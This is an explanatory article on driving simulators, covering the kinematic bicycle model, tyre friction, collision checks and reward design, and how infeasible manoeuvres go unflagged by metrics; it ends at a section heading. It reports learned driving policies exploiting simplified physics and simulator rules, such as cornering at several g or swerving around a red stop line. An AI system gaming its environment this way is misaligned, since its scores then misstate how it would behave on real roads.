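# Simplified vehicle dynamics in driving simulators and the infeasible manoeuvres that learned policies acquire

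## How a driving simulator moves a car, and what counts as an infeasible manoeuvre

A driving simulator is a program that tracks vehicles on a map and computes where each one goes next, several times per simulated second. Researchers use simulators to train driving policies, which are learned functions that take in what a car observes and return a driving command. Learning by trial and error takes far more driving than anyone could safely collect on public roads, so nearly all of it happens in simulation. The fastest simulators model each car as a rectangle whose path depends only on its speed and steering angle, with no tyres, no suspension and usually no delay between a command and its effect. A policy trained on such cars can learn manoeuvres that no real car could perform, and its safety scores may count those manoeuvres as good driving.

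### One step of the simulation

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), of the University of Tartu, provide a recent and fairly typical example in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained policies in PufferDrive, a fast simulator for training driving policies, and hope to run them on a real car in Tartu. Simulated time advances in timesteps (Δt) of 0.1 seconds.

At the start of each step, the simulator builds an observation for each car the policy controls. The observation contains the car's own size and speed, the next two waypoints on its route, the positions and speeds of the 63 nearest objects, and the 200 nearest pieces of road. It includes no camera images, so the policy doesn't have to recognise objects. From the observation, the policy picks a command made up of one of seven accelerations between −4 and +4 m/s² and one of thirteen front-wheel steering angles between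 −38° and +38°.

The vehicle model turns the command into motion. Most simulators of this type use the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the wheels on each axle into one and lets both roll without slipping. Speed changes by

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + a_t\,\Delta t,$$

the heading turns at a rate that depends on speed and steering angle, and the car moves to its new position. A car at 15 m/s under the hardest braking command comes out of the step at 14.6 m/s, about a metre and a half further on.

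Once every car has its new position, the simulator checks for collisions. It represents each vehicle as a rectangle, called a bounding box, so the check takes little computation. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) counts two objects as colliding if their boxes, seen from above, overlap in the same timestep. A similar test detects cars that have left the road.

Finally, the simulator computes the reward, a single number. In the Tartu setup, a car earns 0.25 for reaching a waypoint. It loses up to 1 + 0.1*v* for hitting another vehicle at speed *v*, up to 1 for crossing a red stop line, and up to 0.01 for each timestep in which its acceleration exceeds 3 m/s². The loop repeats for 20 to 40 simulated seconds.

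### Why the learner uses whatever works

Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that the total reward goes up. More exactly, it tries to maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step *t* and γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), which also trains in PufferDrive, sets γ to 0.99, so a reward ten seconds away keeps a little over a third of its weight. The policy begins close to random. After each batch of driving, the algorithm makes commands likelier if they led to more reward than expected and rarer if they led to less. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each change small.

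This procedure uses only the rewards and the states that followed each command, with no reference to real cars. If swinging the front wheels from one steering limit to the other in a tenth of a second avoids a collision penalty, training makes that command more likely, just as it would early braking, without any intention to cheat.

The same is true of every other rule of the simulated world, and some of the clearest examples don't involve vehicle physics. In the Tartu simulator, a red stop line spans only the lane that enters the junction. The policy learned to swing into the oncoming lane and go around the line, which explains about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected when they tested it in another simulator. Fu and colleagues trained a policy among simulated drivers who brake to avoid a crash. It collided in 6.5% of episodes among those drivers, and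 in about 25% among vehicles that replayed recorded human traffic and so could not brake to avoid it. A policy trained among the replayed vehicles collided in 8.7% of episodes with them. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulated drivers' braking, which gave the first policy little reason to learn to avoid collisions itself.

### Speed, and how much of it the simple physics buys

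Simulators usually keep the vehicle model crude to increase throughput, the number of steps they can compute per second. Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues (2024), in *GPUDrive*, say that billions of steps are needed. A team at Apple trained at a much larger scale with Gigaflow, a simulator for self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the cars at once. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, report a training run of over a trillion state transitions, or 1.6 billion km of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs.

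CARLA, a widely used 3D simulator that renders camera images, runs at tens of frames per second, according to *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026). At thirty frames per second, one copy would take about a thousand years to produce a trillion steps.

The fast simulators are fast because they don't render images. *Nocturne* (Vinitsky, Lichtlé et al., 2022) builds a two-dimensional world from nine-second recordings of real traffic made by Waymo's cars, and Waymax, GPUDrive and PufferDrive use the same recordings. Gigaflow uses synthetic maps. *SHRED* (2026) points out that every agent in Gigaflow, including pedestrians, moves by the same bicycle model. The agents' commands set jerk, the rate of change of acceleration.

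| Simulator | World | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nocturne | 2D, recorded scenes | over 2,000 steps a second (Vinitsky and colleagues) |
| Waymax | 2D motion, recorded scenes | 319,000 agent steps a second on a server GPU (Wu and colleagues) |
| GPUDrive | 2D motion, recorded scenes | over 1 million a second (Kazemkhani and colleagues); 22,000 on a server GPU (Wu and colleagues) |
| PufferDrive | 2D, recorded scenes | 745,000 agent steps a second on a server GPU (Wu and colleagues) |
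| Gigaflow | 2D with height lookup, synthetic maps | 4.4 billion transitions an hour on eight GPUs, learning included (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues) |
| CARLA | 3D with camera images | tens of frames a second (Wu and colleagues) |

These numbers are hard to compare. GPUDrive's figure of a million counts every object in the scene, including parked cars, and its developers get only about 200,000 steps a second when they count just the cars that a policy controls. Wu and colleagues work for Applied Intuition, whose competing simulator ranks first in their comparison. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) gives a second figure for PufferDrive of 390,000 steps a second on a single RTX 5090, a consumer card.

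At the detailed end of the range, car makers use vehicle-dynamics packages such as CarSim and IPG CarMaker for chassis design. These compute the load on each wheel, the movement of the suspension and the force at each tyre, typically at timesteps near a millisecond. Engineers use them to predict how one particular car will handle, not to produce a trillion steps of traffic. CARLA is somewhere in between. A policy in CARLA does not set acceleration and steering directly, and the car's response is more complicated than a bicycle model's.

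Simulators may gain little of their speed from leaving out tyres. Fu and colleagues timed the parts of a Waymax step on an ordinary processor and found that moving the vehicles took 0.9 of 131 milliseconds. Most of the rest went on metrics, mainly the search for nearby road edges. Rendering takes far more computation than physics of this kind. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) adds camera-like views to PufferDrive and gets 50,000 agent steps a second on one GPU, while the plain version runs at hundreds of thousands. Learning also slows the system. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play* reports that PufferDrive runs at more than a million steps a second by itself, but at about 46,000 when the neural network and its updates run on the same modest GPU. Wu and colleagues already model tyre cornering forces for the trucks in their simulator, and they claim 1.3 million agent steps a second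 for the system.

So throughput explains the lack of cameras better than it explains the lack of a tyre model. A tyre model does usually need a shorter timestep, which multiplies all the other work, and that is a fair reason to leave it out. Another likely reason is that the recorded scenes contain positions, speeds and box sizes, but nothing about a car's mass or tyres.

### Four things that people call infeasible

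Papers in this field call a manoeuvre infeasible, or count it as a violation, for at least four different reasons.

One is grip, which limits the total horizontal acceleration that tyres can supply to roughly μ*g*, the friction coefficient times gravity. This friction limit is 9.8 m/s² for μ = 1, which is about right for good dry asphalt. A turn of radius *r* at speed *v* takes a lateral acceleration of *v*²/*r*, so a corner of 15 m radius at 15 m/s (54 km/h) takes 15 m/s². A real car would run wide at that speed, but a kinematic bicycle model still follows the corner. Sisask and colleagues saw their early agents take sharp curves at speeds that would be impossible on a real road, so they added a friction limit to PufferDrive.

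Actuator limits are separate from grip limits, because turning the front wheels and pressing the brake pads takes time. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes how a policy in PufferDrive's default model can swing the steering across its whole range, or go from full braking to full throttle, within one timestep. With the Tartu steering angles, that would be 76° in a tenth of a second. A driver who spins the steering wheel as fast as possible turns the road wheels at some tens of degrees per second. At walking pace the tyres would easily bear the simulated swing, even though a driver could not produce it, and a car can exceed its grip in a long bend while the steering stays still.

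Then there is motion that needs solid bodies to pass through each other. Simulators of this kind notice contact but compute no forces from it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put it in one line about Gigaflow: "we only perform collision detection, not collision simulation". What happens after a contact is up to the designers. Nocturne removes the car. In GPUDrive, the penalty for a collision and the end of the episode on collision are both optional, and the default reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. With both options off, two cars that meet in a narrow street could drive straight through each other and each collect the full reward. (Not every overlap comes from a policy, though. About 2% of the vehicles in Nocturne's data already overlap something when the scene begins.)

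The last kind is motion that a car can perform but that people would not choose or tolerate. For example, a car in good condition can brake at 7 m/s² for an ordinary red light on a dry road, but its passengers would complain. Published violation rates often measure this kind of motion. The bounds in *Comfort by Construction* come from passenger tolerance and the extremes of observed human driving, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues state that these lie well inside the physical handling limits. They find unconstrained policies outside the looser set of bounds on far more than a quarter of timesteps. Some of those timesteps may also break a grip or actuator limit, but we cannot determine how many from the rate.

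Waymax has a metric with a potentially misleading name, "kinematic infeasibility", which flags a change of speed faster than 6 m/s² or a path curvature above 0.3 per metre. Fu and colleagues chose these limits from roughly the largest values in recorded drives, so the limits describe what drivers did rather than what cars can do. When Waymax replays the recorded drives position by position, the metric flags 4.33% of episodes, even though real cars drove all of them. Noise in the recordings is the likely cause. The metric also has no limit on lateral acceleration, so it would not flag a turn with a curvature of 0.3 per metre at 15 m/s, which would require 67 m/s², nearly seven times gravity.

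Nocturne's benchmark rules are a little better, because they forbid changes of heading faster than 40 degrees per second to exclude excessively sharp turns. At that rate, lateral acceleration reaches 9.8 m/s² at about 50 km/h, so the rule keeps cars roughly within the limits of tyre grip in town but not on faster roads.

Some of these gaps would affect a policy more than others if it were put into a real car. The car can still carry out an uncomfortable manoeuvre as commanded. If a command exceeds what the tyres or steering can do, however, the car will move differently from the way it did in training, and a policy that has learned to drive through other cars will hit them. Simulated safety records don't show how much a policy depends on such manoeuvres. Gigaflow's policy averaged over 3 million km between incidents, but in a test with less random disturbance than in training and with every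 driver set to put safety first. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that all their work took place in simulation, and that methods for transferring policies to reality are needed before any claims can be made about the physical world.

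## The kinematic bicycle model and the manoeuvres it allows

The kinematic bicycle model describes a car by the position (*x*, *y*) of one reference point, the heading ψ and the speed *v*. At each step the policy supplies an acceleration *a* and a front-wheel steering angle δ. The model then computes the next state by assuming that each wheel moves exactly in the direction it points.

### From two rolling wheels to a turning rate

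Put the reference point in the middle of the rear axle. The rear wheel doesn't steer, so this point can only move along the car's heading:

$$\dot x = v\cos\psi, \qquad \dot y = v\sin\psi, \qquad \dot v = a,$$

where a dot means rate of change. The front axle sits ahead of it by the wheelbase *L*. It moves forward at speed *v* with the rest of the car, and if the heading changes at a yaw rate $\dot\psi$, it also moves sideways at $L\dot\psi$. Since the front wheel points at an angle δ to the body and doesn't slip, sideways motion divided by forward motion has to equal tan δ. So

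$$\dot\psi = \frac{v\tan\delta}{L}, \qquad R = \frac{v}{\dot\psi} = \frac{L}{\tan\delta},$$

where *R* is the radius of the circle that the rear axle follows.

Speed cancels out of the turning radius, so a given steering angle produces the same circle at 1 m/s and at 30 m/s. The car can therefore follow any path at motorway speed that it can follow at walking pace. Nothing in this vehicle model makes it worthwhile to slow down for a bend, so a policy that does slow down does so because of the reward or the traffic.

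Many papers put the reference point at the centre of gravity instead, a distance $l_r$ ahead of the rear axle. Bou Ghosn, Polack and de La Fortelle (2023), in *The Hybrid Extended Bicycle*, write this version as

$$\beta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{l_r\tan\delta}{L}\right), \qquad \dot\psi = \frac{V\tan\delta\cos\beta}{L},$$

with the centre of gravity moving in the direction ψ + β. The extra angle appears because the middle of a turning car doesn't travel quite where its nose points. Papers often call β a slip angle, which is confusing, because no tyre slips in this model and β is pure geometry. With $l_r$ = 0 the equations turn back into the rear-axle version.

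Both versions describe the same rigid-body motion, but *V* is the speed of the centre of gravity in one and of the rear axle in the other, so identical commands give slightly different turns. For a wheelbase of 2.8 m, a centre of gravity halfway along it, a steering angle of 38° and a speed of 15 m/s, the lateral acceleration is 58 m/s² in the centre-of-gravity version and 63 m/s² in the rear-axle version.

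These equations describe the car only by its wheelbase and, in one version, the position of its centre of gravity. Bou Ghosn and colleagues simplify a four-wheel model to the bicycle model by merging the left and right wheels, ignoring roll and pitch, and setting the slip angles of both remaining wheels to zero. The equations contain no forces and therefore no mass. They also omit yaw inertia, so the turning rate jumps to its new value the moment the steering angle changes. They leave out load transfer, which is the shift of weight onto the outer wheels in a bend or the front wheels under braking. They also ignore the road surface, so the modelled car corners the same way on ice as on dry asphalt.

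*Accuracy Evaluation of a Lightweight Analytic Vehicle Dynamics Model for Maneuver Planning* (Ziehn, Ruf and colleagues, 2020) deals with models of this kind, which disregard masses and forces. Such models require little computation, but their accuracy under realistic conditions needs careful evaluation. According to *A Simple Dynamic Model for Aggressive, Near-Limits Trajectory Planning* (2017), a planner that relies on the kinematic bicycle model may plan paths that no car can follow in practice, or its designers may compensate with safety margins so wide that the car drives overcautiously.

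The model does capture some important limits on how a real car moves. In the model, a car can't move sideways, and it can't turn on the spot, because its yaw rate is zero when its speed is zero. Parallel parking takes the same shuffling back and forth as in reality.

### A corner at 6.4 g

Take the rear-axle version with a wheelbase of 2.8 m, a speed of 15 m/s (54 km/h) and the wheels at 38°, the largest angle in the Tartu setup. Then

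$$R = \frac{2.8}{\tan 38^\circ} \approx 3.6\ \text{m}, \qquad \dot\psi = \frac{15}{3.58} \approx 4.2\ \text{rad/s}, \qquad \frac{v^2}{R} \approx 63\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

That is a yaw rate of 240° per second and a lateral acceleration of 6.4 g, while tyres on good dry asphalt can sustain only about 1 g. At 1.5 m/s, the same circle requires only 0.6 m/s², which is typical of parking. The simulator uses the same equations at both speeds and raises no error.

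A policy could use such a corner to make a U-turn in three quarters of a second without braking, with the rear axle staying inside a strip about 7 m wide. A swerve matters more for safety scores. Suppose an obstacle blocks the lane and the next lane, 3.5 m to the side, is free. Steering 38° one way and then the other moves the rear axle across in about half a second, over 6.2 m of road. A car that could use a full 9.8 m/s² of grip for cornering would need 1.2 seconds and 17.6 m, even if its steering reversed instantly. The simulated car can therefore begin a full lane change at about a third of the distance from the obstacle that a real car needs, and the simulator records an avoided collision.

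The reward may do little to discourage this. The Tartu reward gives a penalty of about 0.05 for half a second of violent swerving and up to 2.5 for a collision at 15 m/s. A policy therefore earns more reward by swerving to avoid a collision wherever the vehicle model allows it, which is a good reason for the friction limit that the Tartu team added.

### Where the model is accurate

Engineers also use the kinematic bicycle model to plan paths for real automated cars, and some have tried to find out when it stops being accurate. The best-known answer comes from a 2017 comparison, which *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (Polack, Altché and colleagues, 2018) summarises and builds on.

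Polack and colleagues compared the bicycle model with a much more detailed simulated car, in which tyres slip and weight shifts between the wheels. The car has nine degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving: three for the forward, sideways and turning motion of the whole car, two for roll and pitch, and four for the rotation of the individual wheels. They had the car follow curves of constant radius at different speeds and measured the steering angle it needed. In the bicycle model that angle depends only on the radius, so the model no longer describes the car at speeds where the car needs a noticeably different angle. They concluded that the bicycle model is valid as long as lateral acceleration stays below 0.5μ*g*, half the friction limit.

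The practical effect depends on the road. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (Lowe and Guvenç, 2021) gives widely used ranges of μ for several surfaces, and the other two columns below are calculated from these ranges.

| Surface | Friction coefficient μ | 0.5μ*g* | Speed at that limit on a 15 m radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.8–1 | 3.9–4.9 m/s² | 28–31 km/h |
| Wet | 0.7–0.8 | 3.4–3.9 m/s² | 26–28 km/h |
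| Packed snow | 0.2–0.3 | 1.0–1.5 m/s² | 14–17 km/h |
| Ice | 0.05–0.3 | 0.2–1.5 m/s² | 7–17 km/h |

Polack and colleagues themselves say that low-friction roads need further investigation, so the rows for snow and ice are an extrapolation.

They also turn the criterion into a largest permitted steering angle for each speed:

$$\delta_{\max}(V) = \arctan\!\left[\left(\frac{l_f}{l_r}+1\right)\tan\!\left(\arcsin\frac{0.5\,\mu g\, l_r}{V^2}\right)\right],$$

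where $l_f$ is the distance from the centre of gravity to the front axle. For the 2.8 m car, with its centre of gravity halfway along and μ = 1, this comes to 30° at 5 m/s, 7.8° at 10 m/s and 3.5° at 15 m/s. The full 38° is within the limit only below about 16 km/h. A coarse menu of commands makes this worse. Thirteen evenly spaced angles from −38° to +38° lie 6.3° apart, so at 15 m/s the gentlest turn on such a menu already takes 8.9 m/s² and falls outside the valid range.

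The 0.5μ*g* criterion marks where the bicycle model loses accuracy, well before the car loses grip. A car using between half and all of its available grip still gets round the corner, but not with the steering angle that the model predicts. The comparison also used steady curves, so it doesn't test sudden steering, where a real car's yaw inertia delays the turn.

With the limit in place, the model worked well in a planner. Polack and colleagues ran a planner that used the kinematic bicycle model ten times a second, with a faster controller correcting the errors, on a simulated track with bends as tight as 10 m. The nine-degree-of-freedom car stayed within 0.4 m of its reference path when there were no obstacles. To achieve this, the planner had to aim for about 25 km/h in the tightest bends. Polack and colleagues concede that such a limit may be too harsh in an emergency, when a car may need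 all its grip. A policy in training has no such limit unless somebody adds one, and a sharp turn at speed can help it in a near-collision.

Bou Ghosn and colleagues tested a kinematic planner without the limit in a standard lane change on a nine-degree-of-freedom car. They compared it with a planner whose bicycle model includes slip angles predicted by a neural network. With the kinematic planner, the car strayed at most 0.4 m from the intended path at a target speed of 10 m/s, and 1.1 m at 20 m/s. At 25 m/s the largest error was 3.7 m, about the width of a lane, compared with 0.5 m for the planner that accounts for slip.

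Some of this gap may come from the test setup. In the fastest test, the kinematic planner averaged 27.2 m/s instead of the requested 25 m/s, which made the manoeuvre harder. The neural network had also learned from data from the same simulated car used in the test. Still, the kinematic errors rise with speed as the derivation suggests, and at the top speed they are large enough to put a car in the wrong lane.

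Both of these comparisons set one simulation against another. In *Kinematic and Dynamic Vehicle Models for Autonomous Driving Control Design*, Kong, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) compared models with measurements from a real car. They drove a Hyundai Azera around a winding test track at an average of 13.8 m/s and recorded its position, heading and driver inputs. Then they repeatedly started a model from a measured state, fed it the measured inputs, and checked how far its predicted position drifted from the true one. They tested the kinematic bicycle model and a dynamic bicycle model with simple tyres whose cornering force grows in proportion to slip angle.

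| Prediction time | Kinematic bicycle, mean error | Dynamic bicycle, mean error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0.08 m | 0.07 m |
| 0.4 s | 0.16 m | 0.13 m |
| 0.6 s | 0.27 m | 0.20 m |
| 0.8 s | 0.40 m | 0.27 m |

These figures are for a model timestep of 0.1 s. (With a step of 0.2 s the kinematic error at 0.8 s drops to 0.33 m, because the coarser integration happens to widen the predicted turn, much as tyre slip widens the real one.)

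The kinematic model is fairly accurate for ordinary driving. In 0.8 seconds the car covers about 11 m, and the kinematic prediction misses by 40 cm. A policy that observes its true position every tenth of a second would have plenty of chances to correct an error of that size. At low speed the kinematic bicycle has an advantage over tyre models, which divide by the speed to compute slip angles and so break down near a standstill. A controller that Kong and colleagues built on the kinematic model followed a right turn at 0 to 6 m/s, staying within 3 cm of the path on average and 15 cm at worst.

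It did less well on a path shaped like a sine wave, 4 m in amplitude and 100 m long. The average error was 0.41 m at 10 m/s and 1.08 m at 15 m/s, and the car always turned wider than the controller had predicted. Even the tightest points of this path require a lateral acceleration of only about 1.6 m/s² at 10 m/s and 3.6 m/s² at 15 m/s, both below the 0.5μ*g* bound for a dry road. The tracking errors don't refute the bound, because they also reflect sensor noise and the controller's short planning horizon. But they suggest that the model gets worse gradually, with errors a driver would notice before the bound is reached. In a lane about 3.5 m wide, an average error of a metre uses up most of the spare room on one side of the car.

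### Waymax's two ways of moving a car

Some simulated cars are less constrained than a kinematic bicycle. Fu and colleagues gave Waymax two action models, and a policy can use either.

In the "delta" model, the action is a change of pose (Δ*x*, Δ*y*, Δθ), which the simulator simply adds to the car's current position and heading:

$$x' = x + \Delta x, \qquad y' = y + \Delta y, \qquad \theta' = \theta + \Delta\theta.$$

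The model then computes velocity as displacement divided by Δ*t*. The equations contain no wheelbase and no link between the car's heading and its direction of travel, so a car can slide sideways into a parking space, spin half a turn while standing still, or jump over a queue of traffic in one timestep. The model suits pedestrians as well as cars, and it can replay any recording exactly.

The "bicycle" model takes an acceleration *a* and a path curvature κ, which is one divided by the turning radius. The car moves along its heading, and the heading changes by curvature times distance:

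$$\theta' = \theta + \kappa\left(v\,\Delta t + \tfrac12 a\,\Delta t^2\right).$$

When the policy picks the curvature κ directly, κ replaces tan δ / *L* in the rear-axle model. The wheelbase drops out along with the steering angle, so a bus can turn as tightly as a small hatchback unless someone sets a lower curvature limit for it. The model rules out sideways jumps and spins on the spot, but it still allows cornering at several g.

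The delta model is risky for reinforcement learning, which reinforces whatever motion earns reward. In *EasyChauffeur*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) rejected it for this purpose as unrealistic, because the simulator updates the position directly and many of the resulting moves are kinematically impossible. Preventing such moves through the reward would need intricate tuning. They trained their reinforcement-learning policy with the bicycle model and kept direct poses for imitation learning, in which a network copies recorded human driving and so has less opportunity to learn impossible jumps between positions.

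In tests, a network trained to imitate human driving reached its destination safely in 86% of episodes with direct poses and 74% with bicycle commands. This gives designers of imitation policies a practical reason to choose direct poses, even though they are less physically realistic.

### What the infeasibility rates measure

Fu and colleagues report how often several kinds of driver fail Waymax's "kinematic infeasibility" test. For each pair of consecutive states, the test inverts the bicycle equations to estimate the acceleration and curvature that would connect them. It flags the whole episode if any estimate exceeds 6 m/s² for acceleration or 0.3 per metre for curvature.

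In the table, "cloning" means imitation learning that directly copies recorded actions. DQN, or deep Q-network, is a reinforcement-learning method that estimates the long-run reward of each available action. Wayformer is a traffic-prediction network that Fu and colleagues adapted to drive. "Discrete" means the driver picks from a fixed set of actions. All numbers are percentages of episodes.

| Driver | Action model | Infeasible | Collision | Off-road |
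|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | delta | 4.33 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Recorded human | bicycle | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Recorded human | bicycle, discrete | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Wayformer | delta | 5.40 | 10.68 | 7.89 |
| Cloning | delta | 0.18 | 5.83 | 4.14 |
| Cloning | delta, discrete | 66.25 | 5.97 | 4.42 |
| Cloning | bicycle | 0.00 | 11.20 | 13.59 |
| Cloning | bicycle, discrete | 0.00 | 4.59 | 1.11 |
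| DQN, trained among braking drivers | bicycle, discrete | 0.00 | 6.50 | 3.74 |
| DQN, trained among replayed drivers | bicycle, discrete | 0.00 | 4.91 | 4.31 |

The human figure of 4.33% is probably due to noise in the recordings, which the delta model preserves because it reproduces every recorded position exactly. It takes very little noise to trigger the test. If the recorded position of a car moving at constant speed is shifted forward by 3 cm in a single frame, its apparent speed rises by 0.3 m/s and then drops by 0.6 m/s in the next tenth of a second, which amounts to braking at 6 m/s². At 1 m/s, by the published formula, a sideways error of 3 mm is enough to reach the curvature limit.

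The second row supports this explanation. When Fu and colleagues fitted bicycle commands to the same human drives, the violations disappeared, and the fitted paths stayed within 4 cm of the recordings on average. A shift that small is enough to smooth out noise but is unlikely to make an impossible drive possible.

Discrete delta cloning has by far the highest rate, and Fu and colleagues don't explain it. The likeliest cause is the menu. If the available displacements are, say, 10 cm apart, a car whose true speed falls between two of them has to alternate between a slightly long step and a slightly short one. Each switch changes its apparent speed by 1 m/s within a tenth of a second, an acceleration of 10 m/s². Any spacing above 6 cm would trip the test in this way. Fu and colleagues don't give the spacing they used, but continuous delta cloning learned from the same recordings and tripped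 the test in only 0.18% of episodes, so the menu is a much better suspect than the driving style. (The continuous version probably scores lower than the humans because a network that learns from many drives averages out their noise.)

The 66% infeasibility rate probably reflects a car that jitters by a few centimetres, so it is poor evidence that cloned policies learn to jump or spin. The two delta versions also have almost identical collision and off-road rates, which shows that a driver can fail the infeasibility test in two thirds of its episodes without any visible effect on its safety scores.

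The zeros in the bicycle rows are uninformative for a different reason. The bicycle action model satisfies the test by construction, as Fu and colleagues note, so a policy that uses it would score 0.00% however it drove. The test inverts the same equations that moved the car, so it recovers the acceleration and curvature that the policy commanded, which were already within the limits.

This matters most for the DQN policies, because their reward penalised only collisions and leaving the road. On average they travelled 178% and 215% as far along the route as the recorded human did in the same time. Those averages may exaggerate how fast the policies drove, since any car that keeps moving will travel much farther than a human who waited at a light for most of the recording. The table doesn't show whether the policies took bends much faster than people do.

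The reason is the missing limit on lateral acceleration. The curvature limit amounts to a minimum turning radius of 3.3 m, which for a 2.8 m wheelbase means a steering angle of 40°, and it stays the same at every speed. At 10 m/s (36 km/h) and constant speed, a turn at that limit passes the test with a lateral acceleration of

$$\kappa v^2 = 0.3 \times 10^2 = 30\ \text{m/s}^2,$$

about three times what tyres can supply on good dry asphalt. The corner at 6.4 g passes too, with a curvature of 0.28 per metre. An emergency stop at 7 m/s² fails. The curvature limit keeps cars within dry-road grip only up to about 21 km/h. A limit on κ*v*² would close the gap at almost no cost, since the test already has both the speed and the curvature at every step.

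## Tyre friction: cornering and braking beyond the grip of the road

A car turns because its tyres push it sideways, and the road surface limits how hard they can push. The kinematic bicycle model omits both this force and its limit. A simulator designer can add both by computing the force at each axle, or can cap the acceleration of the whole car without modelling the forces.

### How a tyre makes force

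A tyre touches the road over a contact patch about the size of a hand. When the wheel points exactly where it travels, the tread passes straight through the patch and produces no sideways force. If the wheel instead points a few degrees to the left of its direction of travel, each piece of tread sticks to the road where it lands while the wheel moves on at an angle to it. This bends the tread, and the bent rubber pulls the car to the left. The angle between where the tyre points and where it travels is the slip angle, α.

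At small angles hardly any rubber slides, despite the name. Twice the slip angle bends the tread twice as far and gives twice the force, which is the linear tyre law:

$$F_y = C_\alpha\,\alpha.$$

The constant $C_\alpha$ is the cornering stiffness. *State-Space Modelling and Analysis* (2026) gives its usual range for a car as 30,000 to 90,000 newtons per radian, so one degree of slip produces roughly 500 to 1,600 N.

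At larger angles the tread near the back of the patch, which has bent the furthest, starts to slide. The sliding region spreads forward as the angle grows, and the force rises more slowly until it peaks at about μ$F_z$, the friction coefficient times the load on the tyre. Ordinary road tyres usually peak at 6 to 10 degrees. Beyond the peak the force falls a little, so a driver who responds to a slide by steering further into the bend gets less cornering force.

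The standard description of the whole curve is the Magic Formula, which Hans Pacejka developed at Delft University of Technology:

$$F_y = D\sin\!\big(C\arctan\big(B\alpha - E(B\alpha - \arctan B\alpha)\big)\big).$$

*D* is the peak force, about μ$F_z$. The shape factor *C* determines how far the force falls after the peak, *B* sets the stiffness, and *E* adjusts the bend of the curve near the peak. The product *BCD* is the slope at zero slip, which is the cornering stiffness. Engineers use this formula because it fits measured tyres well, although it isn't derived from the physics of rubber.

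Aertssen, van Alen and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models*, fitted it to the tyres of a 2011 Nissan Leaf on a test machine and scaled the result to match the stiffness of the car's axles. Their parameters for one front tyre under a load of 4,250 N give these forces:

| Slip angle | Linear law | Magic Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2° | 1,210 N | 1,180 N |
| 4° | 2,420 N | 2,190 N |
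| 8° | 4,850 N | 3,430 N |
| 15° | 9,090 N | 4,100 N |

The two laws are within 3% of each other at 2°, and about 10% apart at 4°. At 8° the linear law already gives more than the 4,340 N that friction can supply. (This tyre has a shape factor of only 1.05, so its fitted curve flattens out with almost no fall afterwards.)

### The dynamic bicycle model

The dynamic bicycle model keeps the two-wheel layout and adds mass, yaw inertia and a tyre force at each axle. It needs the car's forward speed $v_x$ and its sideways speed $v_y$, both at the centre of gravity, because the car no longer has to travel where its wheels point. Those speeds and the yaw rate determine the slip angles at the front and rear:

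$$\alpha_f = \delta - \arctan\frac{v_y + l_f\dot\psi}{v_x}, \qquad \alpha_r = -\arctan\frac{v_y - l_r\dot\psi}{v_x}.$$

A tyre law turns the slip angles into forces, and the forces move the car:

$$m(\dot v_y + v_x\dot\psi) = F_{yf}\cos\delta + F_{yr}, \qquad I_z\ddot\psi = l_f F_{yf}\cos\delta - l_r F_{yr},$$

where *m* is the mass and $I_z$ the yaw inertia, the car's resistance to a change in its turning rate.

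Steering gives the front tyres a slip angle, and the resulting force starts to rotate the car. The rotation swings the rear axle outwards, which gives the rear tyres a slip angle too, and their force slows the rotation until the car settles into a steady turn. If the front tyres run out of grip first, the car understeers, following a wider curve than the steering angle would normally produce. The back of the car can slide outwards and the car can spin if the rear tyres run out of grip first.

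Aertssen and colleagues tested the models against the real Leaf. They drove the car around a circle of about 23 m radius at three speeds. They started each model from the car's measured state every tenth of a second and used it to predict the next five seconds. The table gives the root-mean-square sideways error.

| Lateral acceleration | Kinematic bicycle | Dynamic, linear tyres | Dynamic, Magic Formula |
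|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s² | 0.41 m | 0.06 m | 0.06 m |
| 4 m/s² | 1.21 m | 0.30 m | 0.34 m |
| 6 m/s² | 2.94 m | 0.46 m | 0.68 m |

The kinematic model predicted too tight a circle because it has no understeer. With the Leaf's mass and axle stiffnesses, the linear tyre law implies about 0.36° of extra steering for every m/s² of lateral acceleration. At 4 m/s² the driver holds the wheels at about 8.2°, instead of the 6.7° that geometry alone would require. The kinematic model calculates the radius from the full 8.2° and predicts 19 m.

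At 6 m/s² the Magic Formula did worse than the linear law. Aertssen and colleagues attribute this partly to their assumption that friction was the same on the road as on the test machine, and partly to steering flex that their models leave out.

Given that result, linear tyres are probably good enough for a planner that stays within ordinary driving. But they have a serious flaw for reinforcement learning, because the force grows without limit. By the linear law, the Leaf could take a bend of 15 m radius at 20 m/s with its wheels at roughly 20°, a lateral acceleration of 2.7 g. A simulator with mass, yaw inertia and linear tyres would still let a policy learn impossible cornering. The tyre force has to saturate, which a simple law can achieve.

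Ahn (2019), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, used a brush model, which treats the contact patch as a row of independent springs and holds the sideways force at μ$F_z$ once the tread slides. It required estimating only two more values than a linear tyre model, the loads on the front and rear axles. In this simulator, policies for a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car learned to drift around circles at speeds the car could not have reached without sliding. According to *Model Validity in Observers* (2025), the Dugoff model, another simple option, has fewer parameters than the Magic Formula and covers a wide range of conditions, but is less accurate at high slip.

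### The same bend on four surfaces

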